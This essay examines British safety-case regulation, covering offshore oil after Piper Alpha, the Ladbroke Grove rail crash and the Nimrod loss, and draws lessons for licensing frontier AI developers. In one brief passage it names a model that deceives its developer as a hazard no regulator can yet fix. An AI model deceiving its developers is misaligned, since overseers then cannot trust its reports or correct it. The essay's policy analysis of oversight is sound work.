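On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain then governed offshore safety through detailed rules. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces the origins of these rules to the sinking of a drilling rig in 1965. Parliament passed the framework law in 1971, but officials took until 1980 to finish the eleven sets of regulations under it. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest fields were already producing. For most of this period, one department both enforced the safety rules and licensed companies to extract oil, which gave it a potential conflict of interest.

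Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the disaster and reported in November 1990. The first of his 106 recommendations was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The government made regulations requiring this in November 1992, and they came into force on 31 May 1993 under a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The operator of each fixed platform and the owner of each mobile rig now had to show HSE that they could manage safety adequately and would reduce the risk of major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. Existing installations could keep working if their operators or owners submitted a safety case by 30 November 1993. Two years later, it became illegal to run an installation without an accepted case. An AI law with the same timetable would let existing models stay in use for about two and a half years while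 developers wrote their safety cases and the regulator assessed them.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how HSE decided whether to accept a safety case. HSE's specialists read each case and usually discussed their concerns with the company before sending a formal query, called an Issue Note. The company had to resolve a level 1 issue before HSE would accept the case, while a level 2 issue might prevent acceptance. A case manager then made a recommendation, senior officials decided, and HSE informed the company and the workforce's representatives. HSE promised to give the company a chance to respond before rejecting any case.

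By 31 March 1995 HSE had received 216 cases for existing installations and accepted 89. It had issued 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them. No company had yet needed to ask HSE's governing body to review a refusal. In practice, acceptance was more like a negotiation than an exam. HSE was also behind schedule, having finished assessing 92 cases instead of the planned 118. That left more than 120 to assess in the eight months before the deadline. Any installation whose case was still undecided by then would have had to stop operating, so the deadline put pressure on HSE as well as on the companies.

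### The 1995 evaluation

HSE based its evaluation on five studies. It wrote two itself and commissioned the other three from researchers at Aberdeen University, hoping that companies would speak more frankly to outsiders.

| Subject | Carried out by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' views | Aberdeen University | Interviews with 78 people at 21 duty holders and 4 contractors |
| Costs | Aberdeen University | Figures from 19 of the same 21 duty holders |
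| Workers' views | Aberdeen University | 1,102 questionnaires from people flying out to installations |
| Submission and assessment | HSE | Its own records up to 31 March 1995 |
| Risk to life | HSE | Estimates in the safety cases for 13 installations |

These studies are the most detailed evidence available on what companies did under the offshore rule, but they have serious limits. The regulator was evaluating its own regime, and did so before the transition had ended. None of the studies had a comparison group or measured accidents. The Aberdeen researchers chose the companies and kept them anonymous, but three smaller ones were too busy to take part, and the paperwork was probably most burdensome for companies of that size. The researchers had only interviewed managers, and said that a full evaluation would have to examine documents and working practices.

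Those managers mostly approved of the regulations. Many complained of paperwork, but only one company, a drilling contractor, was negative overall, because it thought the rules suited production platforms and not drilling rigs. Among workers, 72 per cent said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and fewer than 1 per cent said it made them less confident. However, nearly a quarter of workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence that the risks had fallen.

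### Where the money went

The cost figures are the most direct evidence of whether reversing the burden of proof leads companies to spend money on safety or on documents. Nineteen companies reported costs of £971 million for 1992–95. They spent £134.5 million of this (14 per cent) on preparing safety cases and almost six times as much, £779.6 million (80 per cent), on engineering work to change the installations. Nearly all the rest, £56.7 million, went on management systems, safety departments, training and better control of hazardous jobs.

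The largest named item was £201.7 million for temporary refuges, where a crew can shelter from fire and smoke until help arrives or they can escape. Companies also spent £120.5 million on moving living quarters or separating them from the rest of the plant, £77.5 million on emergency valves and £69.7 million on gas detection. Another £240.3 million, nearly a third of the engineering total, is listed only as "other" engineering work, so readers cannot check what it paid for.

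Companies probably understated what they spent on paperwork. Only six oil companies counted the time of managers and senior executives, and the Aberdeen researchers estimated that the industry had left out about £100 million of such costs. Even if these 19 companies had spent that entire £100 million on preparing safety cases, they would still have spent more than three times as much on engineering as on the cases.

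Some of the £134.5 million also counts as safety investment. To write a safety case, a company had to estimate how often each kind of accident would happen and how many people it would kill. Managers said this work revealed risks they hadn't known about and helped them decide which to tackle first. How much a company learned depended on who did the work. Most hired consultants for the calculations, and some managers found it hard to accept results that contradicted their own experience. By 1995 many companies were moving the work in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the business and would still be there to answer questions after the case was submitted.

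The spending did not pay for itself in the short term. Companies reported less than £20 million in total financial benefits for 1988–95, although they all said there were other benefits they could not quantify, such as fewer accidents and less lost production. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from better management and fewer ordinary accidents. A company that considered only its profits over the next few years would not have done this work voluntarily.

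### Disaster, valves or safety cases

It is much harder to show that the safety case caused the spending, because companies had just seen a platform burn and the government had ordered them to fit particular equipment. Regulations made in 1989 required pipelines to have emergency shutdown valves, which can cut off the flow of oil or gas to a fire. These regulations did not reverse the burden of proof, since the government decided what was needed and companies had to install it.

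The yearly figures for the 19 companies, in the prices of the time, make it possible to separate the valves from everything else.

| Year | Emergency valves (£m) | All other safety spending (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| 1989 | 16.5 | 40.1 |
| 1990 | 294.2 | 97.5 |
| 1991 | 111.4 | 110.7 |
| 1992 | 38.7 | 213.9 |
| 1993 | 32.4 | 235.0 |
| 1994 | 33.9 | 296.9 |
| 1995 | 11.0 | 298.0 |

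These figures cover only the extra spending that companies linked to Piper Alpha, Cullen's report and the new regulations, and part of the 1995 figure is a projection. The valve rule had the fastest effect in the table. Companies spent £294.2 million on valves in 1990, most of it before Cullen reported. When a regulator knows which device will reduce a risk, ordering companies to fit it can prompt heavy spending within a year or two. But such rules can be slow to write, and officials needed most of a decade to write the older offshore ones. For the AI hazards that cause most concern, such as a model that deceives its developer, no regulator could yet name the equivalent of a shutdown valve.

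Other safety spending had been growing since 1988, well before the safety case became law, which suggests that the disaster alone had some effect. But this spending was still fairly modest in 1990 and roughly tripled by 1994. The increase fits the timing of Cullen's report and the regulations that followed. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies need several years to design and build a refuge after deciding they want one.

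Nine of the 21 duty holders said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report, and one company called the regulations a "happy coincidence" because it had been improving its management anyway. Burden reversal may still have influenced the companies that credited Cullen, since they had learned from his report two years in advance that they would need safety cases. HSE also noted that some of the work done before 1993 was probably in anticipation of the regulations.

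Between 1988 and 1995, the whole industry spent an extra £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety, of which the Aberdeen researchers attributed £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion to the regulations. This split depends on companies' judgement of why they had spent the money, and many said they could not easily separate the reasons. The researchers also describe the 1992–95 spending inconsistently, in one place as the result of Cullen's recommendations and the regulations together, and in another as specific to safety cases. Reversing the burden of proof seems to have caused a substantial part of the extra spending, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as just over half.

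### What the assessors changed

HSE also examined the results of its queries in a limited sample of cases, where about 10 per cent of Issue Notes led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45 per cent led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 per cent led it to supply more information. If the same proportions held for all 588 serious notes, assessment would have produced about 59 improvements by March 1995.

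Some of these improvements were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after HSE asked what would happen if the mooring system failed. Another agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat, and a third brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year. The changes ranged in cost from about £10,000 to £8 million.

HSE argued that the threat of assessment might have improved safety at least as much as assessment itself, because companies that expected close questioning had a reason to find and fix problems before they submitted a case. The cost figures give this some support, since the companies appear to have proposed most of the £779.6 million of engineering work themselves, with assessors adding a little. But an assessor who missed serious faults would also have asked for many clarifications and few changes, so the low rate of improvement from assessment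 is consistent with either a strong deterrent or weak scrutiny. Telling them apart would require an independent inspection of the installations whose cases HSE had accepted, which HSE came close to doing a decade later.

### The estimated fall in deaths

HSE used 13 safety cases to estimate how much the planned work would reduce deaths. It multiplied each person's yearly risk of death by the number of people exposed, doubling the official number on board to include the crew on shore leave. One steel platform from 1978 carried 155 people, so 310 were exposed. Before the work, each faced a yearly risk of 3.9 in 1,000, which gives about 1.2 expected deaths a year. The operator calculated that the work would cut the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 expected deaths a year.

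Across all 13 installations, estimated deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 to 1.19 a year. Three old platforms, including the one above, accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. Estimated deaths on the other ten fell by roughly half, but from a much lower starting point. A small, normally unmanned platform had the highest individual risk in the sample, at 5.2 in 1,000 for someone there continuously, and the planned work did not reduce that risk.

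These figures are predictions from the operators' own safety cases, and operators seeking acceptance had an interest in showing a large reduction. HSE chose these 13 because they contained risk estimates for before and after the work, and it did not test whether they were typical. It suggested that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but too much optimism about the new equipment would not, because it affects only the second estimate. HSE added that companies were rebuilding the three old platforms partly for commercial reasons. The estimate is best read as evidence that companies had found large, fixable risks on old installations, not as a count of lives saved.

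If the pattern is real, requiring operators to prove safety reduced risk most where old equipment still lacked known fixes. Frontier AI has fewer known fixes still to be applied, and developers replace their models every few months, so the offshore estimate is a poor guide to how much risk a similar duty would remove from AI.

### Design cases that came too late

The regulations also required operators to submit a safety case while they were designing a new installation, when changes are cheapest. HSE had received 13 of these design cases by March 1995 and complained that some arrived too late for its assessment to affect the project much. Some projects were already well advanced when the duty took effect, but part of the problem would have arisen anyway, because details emerge only as engineers complete a design. A case with enough detail to assess therefore tends to arrive after the main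 decisions, and an earlier case gives the assessor little to examine. HSE took no formal action over late cases during the transition and planned to discuss with the industry how much detail it really needed.

The same conflict would arise for AI if a developer needed acceptance before training, because the developer would learn from tests what the model could do only after spending most of the money. The offshore experience suggests that regulators should expect design-stage cases to arrive late unless they accept rough ones.

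### Did companies leave?

HSE recorded one clear case of a duty holder leaving the market. The owner of a floating drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. British workers no longer faced the danger, but crews elsewhere may have faced it instead. The evaluation does not record what happened to the rig.

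However, 15 of the 16 oil and gas operators in the survey said that the regulations had benefited their overseas operations. Three large oil companies reported using the safety case approach worldwide. A few of the largest operators thought it gave them a competitive advantage in other markets, although several respondents said that competition and local law limited how much of it they could use abroad. This evidence also consists of what managers said, and the researchers could not quantify the benefit.

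Whether a company left depended largely on whether it could move its equipment. An operator with a platform fixed to the seabed had to comply or abandon its oil, whereas the owner of a mobile rig could hire it out in another country. AI developers are more like rig owners, since they can train or release a model in many places. But like the oil companies, they may prefer to use one set of safety methods everywhere. Such habits can last: in a government review more than twenty years later, a drilling company said that some firms were working to the British standard on all their rigs.

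### What inspectors found a decade later

Between 2004 and 2007 HSE ran an inspection programme, Key Programme 3 (KP3), to check whether companies were maintaining their installations. By then every installation in operation needed an accepted safety case. Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, reports that inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 duty holders. They concentrated on safety-critical equipment, whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, a team of three gave each topic a colour: red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance.

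The results were poor. Offshore Technology, a trade publication, reported that 58 per cent of the installations scored red or amber for the physical state of the plant. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. Powell, who headed HSE's offshore division, was particularly concerned about the ventilation and doors of temporary refuges and about the deluge systems that spray water on a fire, all of which had been key issues after Piper Alpha. The refuges had been the largest named item of engineering spending in 1992–95, but in many cases companies had not maintained them properly.

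Powell traces the decline to the low oil prices of the 1990s, when companies cut their offshore workforce and did less maintenance. Senior managers closely followed injuries such as falls but had few good measures of whether the defences against a major accident still worked. Financial analysts regularly compared companies' costs, which kept up the pressure to cut them, but nobody regularly compared their risks. In *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure*, Izundu (2007) quotes Ian Whewell, then head of HSE's offshore division, as saying that better planning, training and standards could bring significant improvements without major capital expenditure.

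Companies often set performance standards for safety equipment that nobody could measure, or used one standard for systems that differed between installations, so managers on shore could not tell whether a device met its standard. Many offshore workers did not understand how the safety case related to the equipment they maintained. Many companies also claimed in their safety cases that continuous improvement made their management better than average, but according to Powell, few had any formal structure for improving. An assessor would have had to visit such a company to discover that it had little basis for its claim.

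KP3 shows that acceptance of a safety case does not by itself keep safety spending up. A company has the strongest reason to spend just before the regulator's decision, because its revenue depends on the outcome. After acceptance, the equipment still has to work every day, but neglect may go unnoticed for years. HSE could still inspect installations, and between March 2005 and October 2007 it served 18 improvement or prohibition notices over their condition. An AI developer would face the same temptation to neglect any safeguard that needs constant upkeep, such as monitoring users for misuse or protecting a model from theft.

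The ten mobile drilling rigs that HSE inspected were in better condition overall than the other installations, although they were no better at maintaining safety-critical equipment. Drilling companies had been the most sceptical about safety cases in 1995, so enthusiasm for the regime is unlikely to explain the difference. Powell suggests several commercial reasons. Rigs have a resale value, customers audit them before and during hire, and an owner loses income when a rig breaks down. Rigs are also simpler than production platforms, and ten is a small sample. Still, the finding suggests that pressure from customers can sometimes improve an installation's condition when an accepted safety case does not.

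Oil & Gas UK (OGUK), the industry's trade association, accepted that operators had cut maintenance too far but denied that the installations were unsafe. Its safety director, Chris Allen, pointed out that HSE would have had a duty to shut down any unsafe installation. Any company that holds a regulator's permission could use the same reasoning to defend itself. In a 2012 paper, OGUK nevertheless maintained that the 1992 regulations had "undoubtedly transformed" the industry's approach to managing hazards.

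Paterson also sees KP3 as a reason to doubt that the safety case is completely effective, but he argues for improving the regime rather than abandoning it. He was replying in part to the American lawyer Rena Steinzor, who had asked whether BP's familiarity with safety cases in the North Sea contributed to the attitude to risk behind the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. KP3 cannot settle that dispute because it did not compare the UK industry with one that faced the same oil prices under a different rule.

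Companies responded to the inspections. HSE threatened to name those that failed to improve, and the industry began sharing figures on maintenance backlogs and leaks so that companies could compare themselves. The industry claimed, according to Energy Voice, to have spent more than £4 billion over four years to reduce the risk of major incidents. Oil prices had also risen steeply by then, which made old platforms worth repairing, so the inspections were not the only cause. HSE's 2009 follow-up review found good progress, though SHP reported that more work was needed to maintain it.

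### Longer documents

Safety cases grew longer as the equipment aged. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes documents of 800 to 1,000 pages. Thompson and Taylor, who worked for a consultancy in Aberdeen, supported the regime but thought it had drifted from Cullen's intention towards box-ticking. They counted 17 regulations in the 1992 safety case rules and 41 in the 2015 version, which Britain adopted to comply with a European directive passed after Deepwater Horizon.

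Thompson and Taylor attribute part of the growth in safety cases to the way HSE divides up assessment. Separate specialists assess subjects such as wells, corrosion, electrical systems and emergency response, often with their own templates. Because the case has to be self-contained, the company must include enough detail to satisfy each specialist. It also has to cover workplace matters that have little to do with major accidents, such as lavatories and room temperature. Each request may be reasonable, but together they produce a document that few people on the installation will read. Thompson and Taylor proposed giving the workforce a shorter version and letting assessors look up technical details in the company's databases.

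A stronger team of assessors might therefore lead companies to write longer documents as well as build safer systems. An AI regulator would probably need specialists in biology, cybersecurity and interpretability, and could easily repeat the offshore pattern unless someone limited what those specialists asked companies to write down.

HSE reviewed the 2015 regulations in 2019–20. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) gathered evidence for the review through small online surveys, workshops and interviews. Twenty of the 21 duty holders who answered agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to manage major accident hazards, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. The one duty holder who disagreed argued that a company's whole management system controls the hazards, not "just one safety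 case that few people read".

HSE concluded from these answers that the regime was still fit for purpose. The review was meant to find out whether the risk of major accidents had fallen, but on this point it relied on the opinions of people who worked within the system and did not measure the risk. Their support carries some weight, because companies that pay for a rule usually have a reason to complain about it, but it may also reflect what they had already invested in complying.

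The same people were less happy with the length of the safety cases. Some had passed 1,000 pages, and workshop participants said that the size put workers off reading them. One operator complained that longer cases took resources away from "genuine safety improvements". Of 21 duty holders, eight disagreed that the 2015 changes had enhanced the regime and six agreed.

Moving 320 installations to the new rules cost companies about £43 million, or about £134,000 per installation. Some of this money produced little more than paperwork. The rules required each company to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, which one HSE inspector said "does nothing". The accompanying cost analysis, also titled *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, estimates that 72 such policies cost about £3.5 million in total. These sums are small compared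 with what companies spent on engineering in the 1990s. But by 2015 the industry had already built its refuges and moved its living quarters, so a new round of safety cases could no longer prompt the same kind of investment.

### Safety leadership and leaks

In 2018 HSE warned companies that their safety performance had stagnated. Between January 2022 and October 2024 it inspected how senior managers were controlling major hazards, and it published the results in *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025). HSE (2025) credits the programme with unprecedented cooperation between companies. It also found that the industry was willing to let its barriers against major accidents deteriorate further instead of repairing them, and that job cuts had reduced skills and knowledge. Companies still struggled to judge the combined risk of several faults at once.

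HSE's warning about worn-out barriers closely resembles KP3's main finding from nearly two decades earlier. These inspections don't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk because, according to SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK’s HSE Energy Division)*, inspectors did not score companies or rank them against each other. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (December 2025), inspector Scott Templeton describes a similar gap between documents and practice. Before maintaining equipment, workers have to isolate it from the oil or gas in the rest of the plant. Templeton said most operators had suitable written procedures, but "people are not following them".

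CIR Magazine's *HSE warning over offshore process isolation failures* reports that failed isolations are one of the main causes of hydrocarbon releases, which are leaks of oil or gas. These leaks are the best available sign of whether the risk of another Piper Alpha is falling, because they are far more common than disasters and any of them could ignite. Published accounts disagree about the trend. Offshore Technology quotes HSE's Steve Walker as saying, after KP3, that releases were rising, while Allen said that large ones had fallen from about 20 a year to four or five. Both could be right if small leaks increased while large ones became rarer. Soon afterwards, Energy Voice reported HSE figures showing that leaks had fallen by 20 per cent in a year to a record low.

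None of these statements compares leaks before and after safety cases became compulsory. A simple count of leaks would also be misleading, because the total falls when platforms close. HSE had expected 386 installations to move to the 2015 rules, but only 320 did. Changes in reporting also affect the count. One duty holder told Burger that the 2015 regulations had led companies to report many more minor leaks. A fair test of the regime would need the number of leaks per working installation, under a single definition, from before 1993 to the present.

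## Evidence from accident inquiries in rail and military aviation

HSE inspectors found neglected equipment on offshore platforms that had not had a disaster. In other industries, much of what we know about bad safety cases comes from inquiries into fatal accidents. Two British inquiries examined safety cases closely. Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, led the inquiry into a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London, which killed 31 people on 5 October 1999. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

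Inquiries start from accidents, so they are a poor guide to how common bad safety cases are. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have an accepted safety case, and 100 of those cases are worthless. If 10% of those 100 organisations have a fatal accident, and 1% of the other 900 do, there will be 10 accidents in the first group and 9 in the second. More than half of the inquiries will then find a worthless safety case, even though 90% of the cases were sound. Investigators also know which hazard caused the accident, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Nobody can rerun the accident under a different rule to see whether the outcome would have been better.

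An inquiry can show how people came to approve a document when the problem it addressed was still unsolved. Investigators read internal papers and question the people who signed them, which the Aberdeen researchers did not do when they interviewed offshore managers.

### Railtrack as assessor

The Railways Act 1993 broke up British Rail, the state company that had run both the tracks and the trains. Railtrack took over the tracks and signals, while private companies ran the trains. In *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000*, a doctoral thesis on how the new industry managed risk, Smith (2002) writes that politicians largely left safety to industry experts, who borrowed the safety case from the nuclear and oil industries.

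Railtrack submitted its safety case to HSE for acceptance, and each train operator submitted its own to Railtrack. An operator could not run trains without an accepted case, so this was a default-halt rule, and a private company, Railtrack, assessed the cases of most duty holders.

Railtrack knew the network better than any official and had good reason to keep dangerous operators off its tracks. But it earned much of its income from operators' track fees, so refusing a safety case meant turning away a customer. Some of the risks also came from Railtrack's own equipment, so it was not a neutral judge of them. For example, Railtrack would have had to admit that a signal was badly placed before it could decide whether an operator had prepared its drivers for it.

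One such signal, SN109, stood outside Paddington station. On the morning of the crash, a Thames Trains driver passed it at red and collided with a First Great Western express. According to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, an article by the trade union law firm Thompsons, this was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed SN109 at red.

Railway Gazette reports that drivers found the signals in this area hard to read because low bridges and, from 1995, overhead wires obscured them. The line curved, so drivers had to count across a row of lights to work out which one applied to their track, while the lights appeared and disappeared behind obstacles. Two trains had collided nearby in November 1995. In February 1998 an express passed SN109 in the same circumstances as the later crash and stopped just short of another train. Cullen found a "lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond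 to recommendations from the inquiries into these two incidents.

Railtrack could discover the hazard from its incident reports without a safety case. It needed a reason to act on them, and its accepted safety case evidently did not provide one. A company can truthfully write in its safety case that it investigates every such incident, even if nobody follows up the results, and an assessor who reads only that document will not find out. An AI developer might likewise describe an excellent system for reporting dangerous behaviour by its models and then fail to act on the reports.

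### How much a safeguard is worth

The express in the 1998 incident had automatic train protection, which applies the brakes if a driver is about to pass a red signal, but it was not working. ALARP required the whole industry to install such equipment unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit, and that judgment varies greatly with the estimates used.

Smith reports that experts for different parties at the Ladbroke Grove inquiries reached radically different conclusions using the same methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a braking system costs £30 million and the regulator regards anything over £3 million per death prevented as grossly disproportionate. An expert who expects the system to prevent 15 deaths puts the cost at £2 million per death, so the company must install it, while an expert who expects it to prevent 5 puts the cost at £6 million per death,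 so the company may refuse.

The railways had decades of accident records. Experts on AI catastrophes have nothing comparable, and their estimates of the risk could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer required to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) could therefore probably find a respectable expert whose estimate was low enough to justify omitting almost any expensive safeguard. An assessor would have to challenge the estimate as well as check the arithmetic.

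### What happened to the rail safety case

Smith concludes that the safety case regime had failed. In his account, the safety regulators relied so heavily on Railtrack that they were partly its captives. The industry's economic regulators imposed severe financial penalties for missing performance targets, which pushed companies to put punctuality before safety. Much of the work went to subcontractors outside the regulated part of the industry. Smith suggests punitive fines and prosecutions for corporate killing as alternatives.

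These are plausible explanations for why an accepted case might change little, and the pressure from financial penalties has a parallel in the race to release AI models. But Smith's evidence comes from documents and interviews about one industry, which was being privatised while it adopted safety cases, so it is hard to separate the effects of the safety case from those of breaking up British Rail. The evidence also can't show whether heavier fines would have made anyone fix SN109.

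Cullen concluded nearly the opposite, and his second report, which covers safety cases in chapter 7, recommended expanding the regime. Smith calls this proposal "ill advised". By then, new regulations had made HSE responsible for accepting train operators' cases instead of Railtrack, so a public body assessed them directly. Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reports that the government immediately accepted all 74 of the report's recommendations when Cullen published it on 20 September 2001. Two weeks later, Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency.

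Cullen supported safety cases after investigating both a disaster that led Britain to adopt them offshore and one that happened under a safety case regime. His position is consistent if the main faults on the railways were the choice of assessor and the failure to follow up. It would be less convincing to someone who thinks the documents themselves encourage complacency.

In 2006 Britain replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates for train operators and safety authorisations for the companies that run the tracks, to implement a European directive intended partly to give railways common rules across countries. A company still may not operate without approval, so the default-halt rule remains. But the regulator now checks whether the company's system for managing safety meets common criteria, instead of judging a self-contained argument that its railway is safe. Under a related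 European rule, the company itself decides whether a later change is significant enough to need an independent assessor.

Britain did not make this reform in response to an inquiry finding safety cases useless, so it is weak evidence against them. It does show that a government can drop the requirement for a safety case and still bar companies from operating until they are approved. For AI, that might mean licensing developers with good security, testing and incident reporting, without asking them to prove that a particular model is safe. Companies would have less reason to write persuasively, but also less reason to pay for research that answers the hardest questions about the model.

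### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

The Nimrod, serial number XV230, caught fire minutes after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The hazard of hot air pipes close to the fuel system had existed since about 1969. Engineers had added another hot pipe around 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment around 1989.

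The government published Haddon-Cave's findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod after the aircraft had been flying for about 30 years. According to the Review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. Some writers give much larger figures, possibly because they confuse this safety case with a second one, which cost more than £3 million in fees according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

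Three organisations took part. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft, was the customer. It hired the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to identify the hazards in the first phase and assess them in the second. In the third phase, the project team itself dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems rushed its part of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These included the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, fuel igniting on the hot pipes. BAE Systems had listed it, but nobody had finished working out how serious it was.

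BAE Systems then presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the misleading impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The customer could have found this out by reading the reports carefully, but it did not, and QinetiQ's representatives had not read them either. Both organisations still signed off the work.

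The project team still had to deal with the open hazards. It classed the fire risk as "tolerable", which meant that the ministry had officially accepted a hazard nobody had properly investigated. Haddon-Cave considered the basis for this classification plainly inadequate. Better information should have been available, but *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, notes that nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past failures of the hot air pipes.

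The team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that someone had made a mistake in the hazard assessment, which could have identified the risk. According to a BBC report reposted in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that, knowing what they knew by then, they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly.

The companies responded cautiously to the Review. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report. Investigators had photographs and recording equipment, but enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems' objection concerns the physical cause of the fire, however, and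 the safety case was poor because it left so many hazards unresolved, which would have been true even if the aircraft had never caught fire.

### Why nobody stopped it

None of the three organisations had much to gain from a thorough safety case. BAE Systems would finish its contract once the customer accepted the work, and QinetiQ was also working for that customer. The ministry operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and decided whether it was good enough. No outside regulator could ground the fleet if the case was late or weak. Nimrod is therefore better evidence about self-assessment than about a default-halt rule. AI developers that write safety cases for their own internal release decisions are in much the same position as the ministry.

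The ministry also badly needed the aircraft. It had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but the replacement was late, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had increased demand. A safety case that showed a catastrophic fire risk would have forced commanders to choose between an expensive repair and going without a surveillance aircraft in wartime.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how money and attention moved elsewhere during these years. From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. The ministry also abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of management above him. A former senior officer recalled that promotion had once depended on managing airworthiness well, but by 2004 depended on managing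 money.

In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned of low staffing, declining experience and too much work for too few aircraft. Officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Three years later the ministry began a formal process for identifying hazards, while still cutting resources the team had said were already too low.

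The offshore companies had spent almost six times as much on engineering as on their safety cases, while the ministry bought a safety case and made almost no safety investment as a result. One possible explanation is that an offshore operator would have had to stop production if HSE had refused its case, whereas the ministry faced no such loss. Other explanations are possible, including the Piper Alpha disaster itself.

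### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that a shared assumption had undermined the whole process. The people involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This could happen without any dishonesty, because people who are already sure an aircraft is safe will find it hard to spend weeks on an unclassified hazard.

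Thirty years of flying without a certain kind of disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the upper bound on the disaster's yearly rate is still about 3/30. The record is therefore compatible with losing an aircraft every ten years or so. Even this calculation assumes constant risk, whereas the Nimrod fleet was ageing and engineers had modified it. AI developers have far shorter records than the RAF had, and each new model differs more from its predecessor than successive versions of the Nimrod differed from each other, so "nothing has gone wrong so far" would be a very poor argument in a frontier safety case.

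Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. In his 2017 speech to the Nuclear Industry Association, he listed the shortcomings he had found. The documents were too long, used obscure language, hid important hazards among trivial ones and were out of proportion to the risk. Companies routinely outsourced the writing, left out the people who operated the equipment, ignored the effects of age and spent their effort digging up old design records. They treated compliance as the goal, audited the process instead of the content, and let the finished case go out of date. Safety cases also became self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them set out to show that the system was safe.

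Outsourcing the work of proving safety matters particularly for safety investment because the knowledge gained may leave with the consultant, as offshore managers had realised by 1995. AI developers have less need to outsource because they employ most of the people who understand their models, but they could still give the work to a compliance department that has little contact with the researchers.

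Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the risk consultancy Risktec, reports that he defined a risk case as one that provides reasonable confirmation that an organisation is managing risks to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The organisation would set out what could go wrong and how it was addressing those risks, without having to declare the system safe. He wanted these documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

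The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations but refused to rename the safety case. The MOD guidance document *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* keeps the old term, and in November 2025 HAW Hamburg (2025), a German university, advertised a lecture about the "Air System Safety Case" for a new RAF Chinook helicopter. According to the advertisement, the case is meant to help the chief engineer understand the risk and pass it to the person who must finally accept it, which is fairly close to what Haddon-Cave wanted. The ministry also set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate airworthiness more independently. That reform probably matters more than the name, because under it the project team would have had to persuade someone outside its own chain of command.

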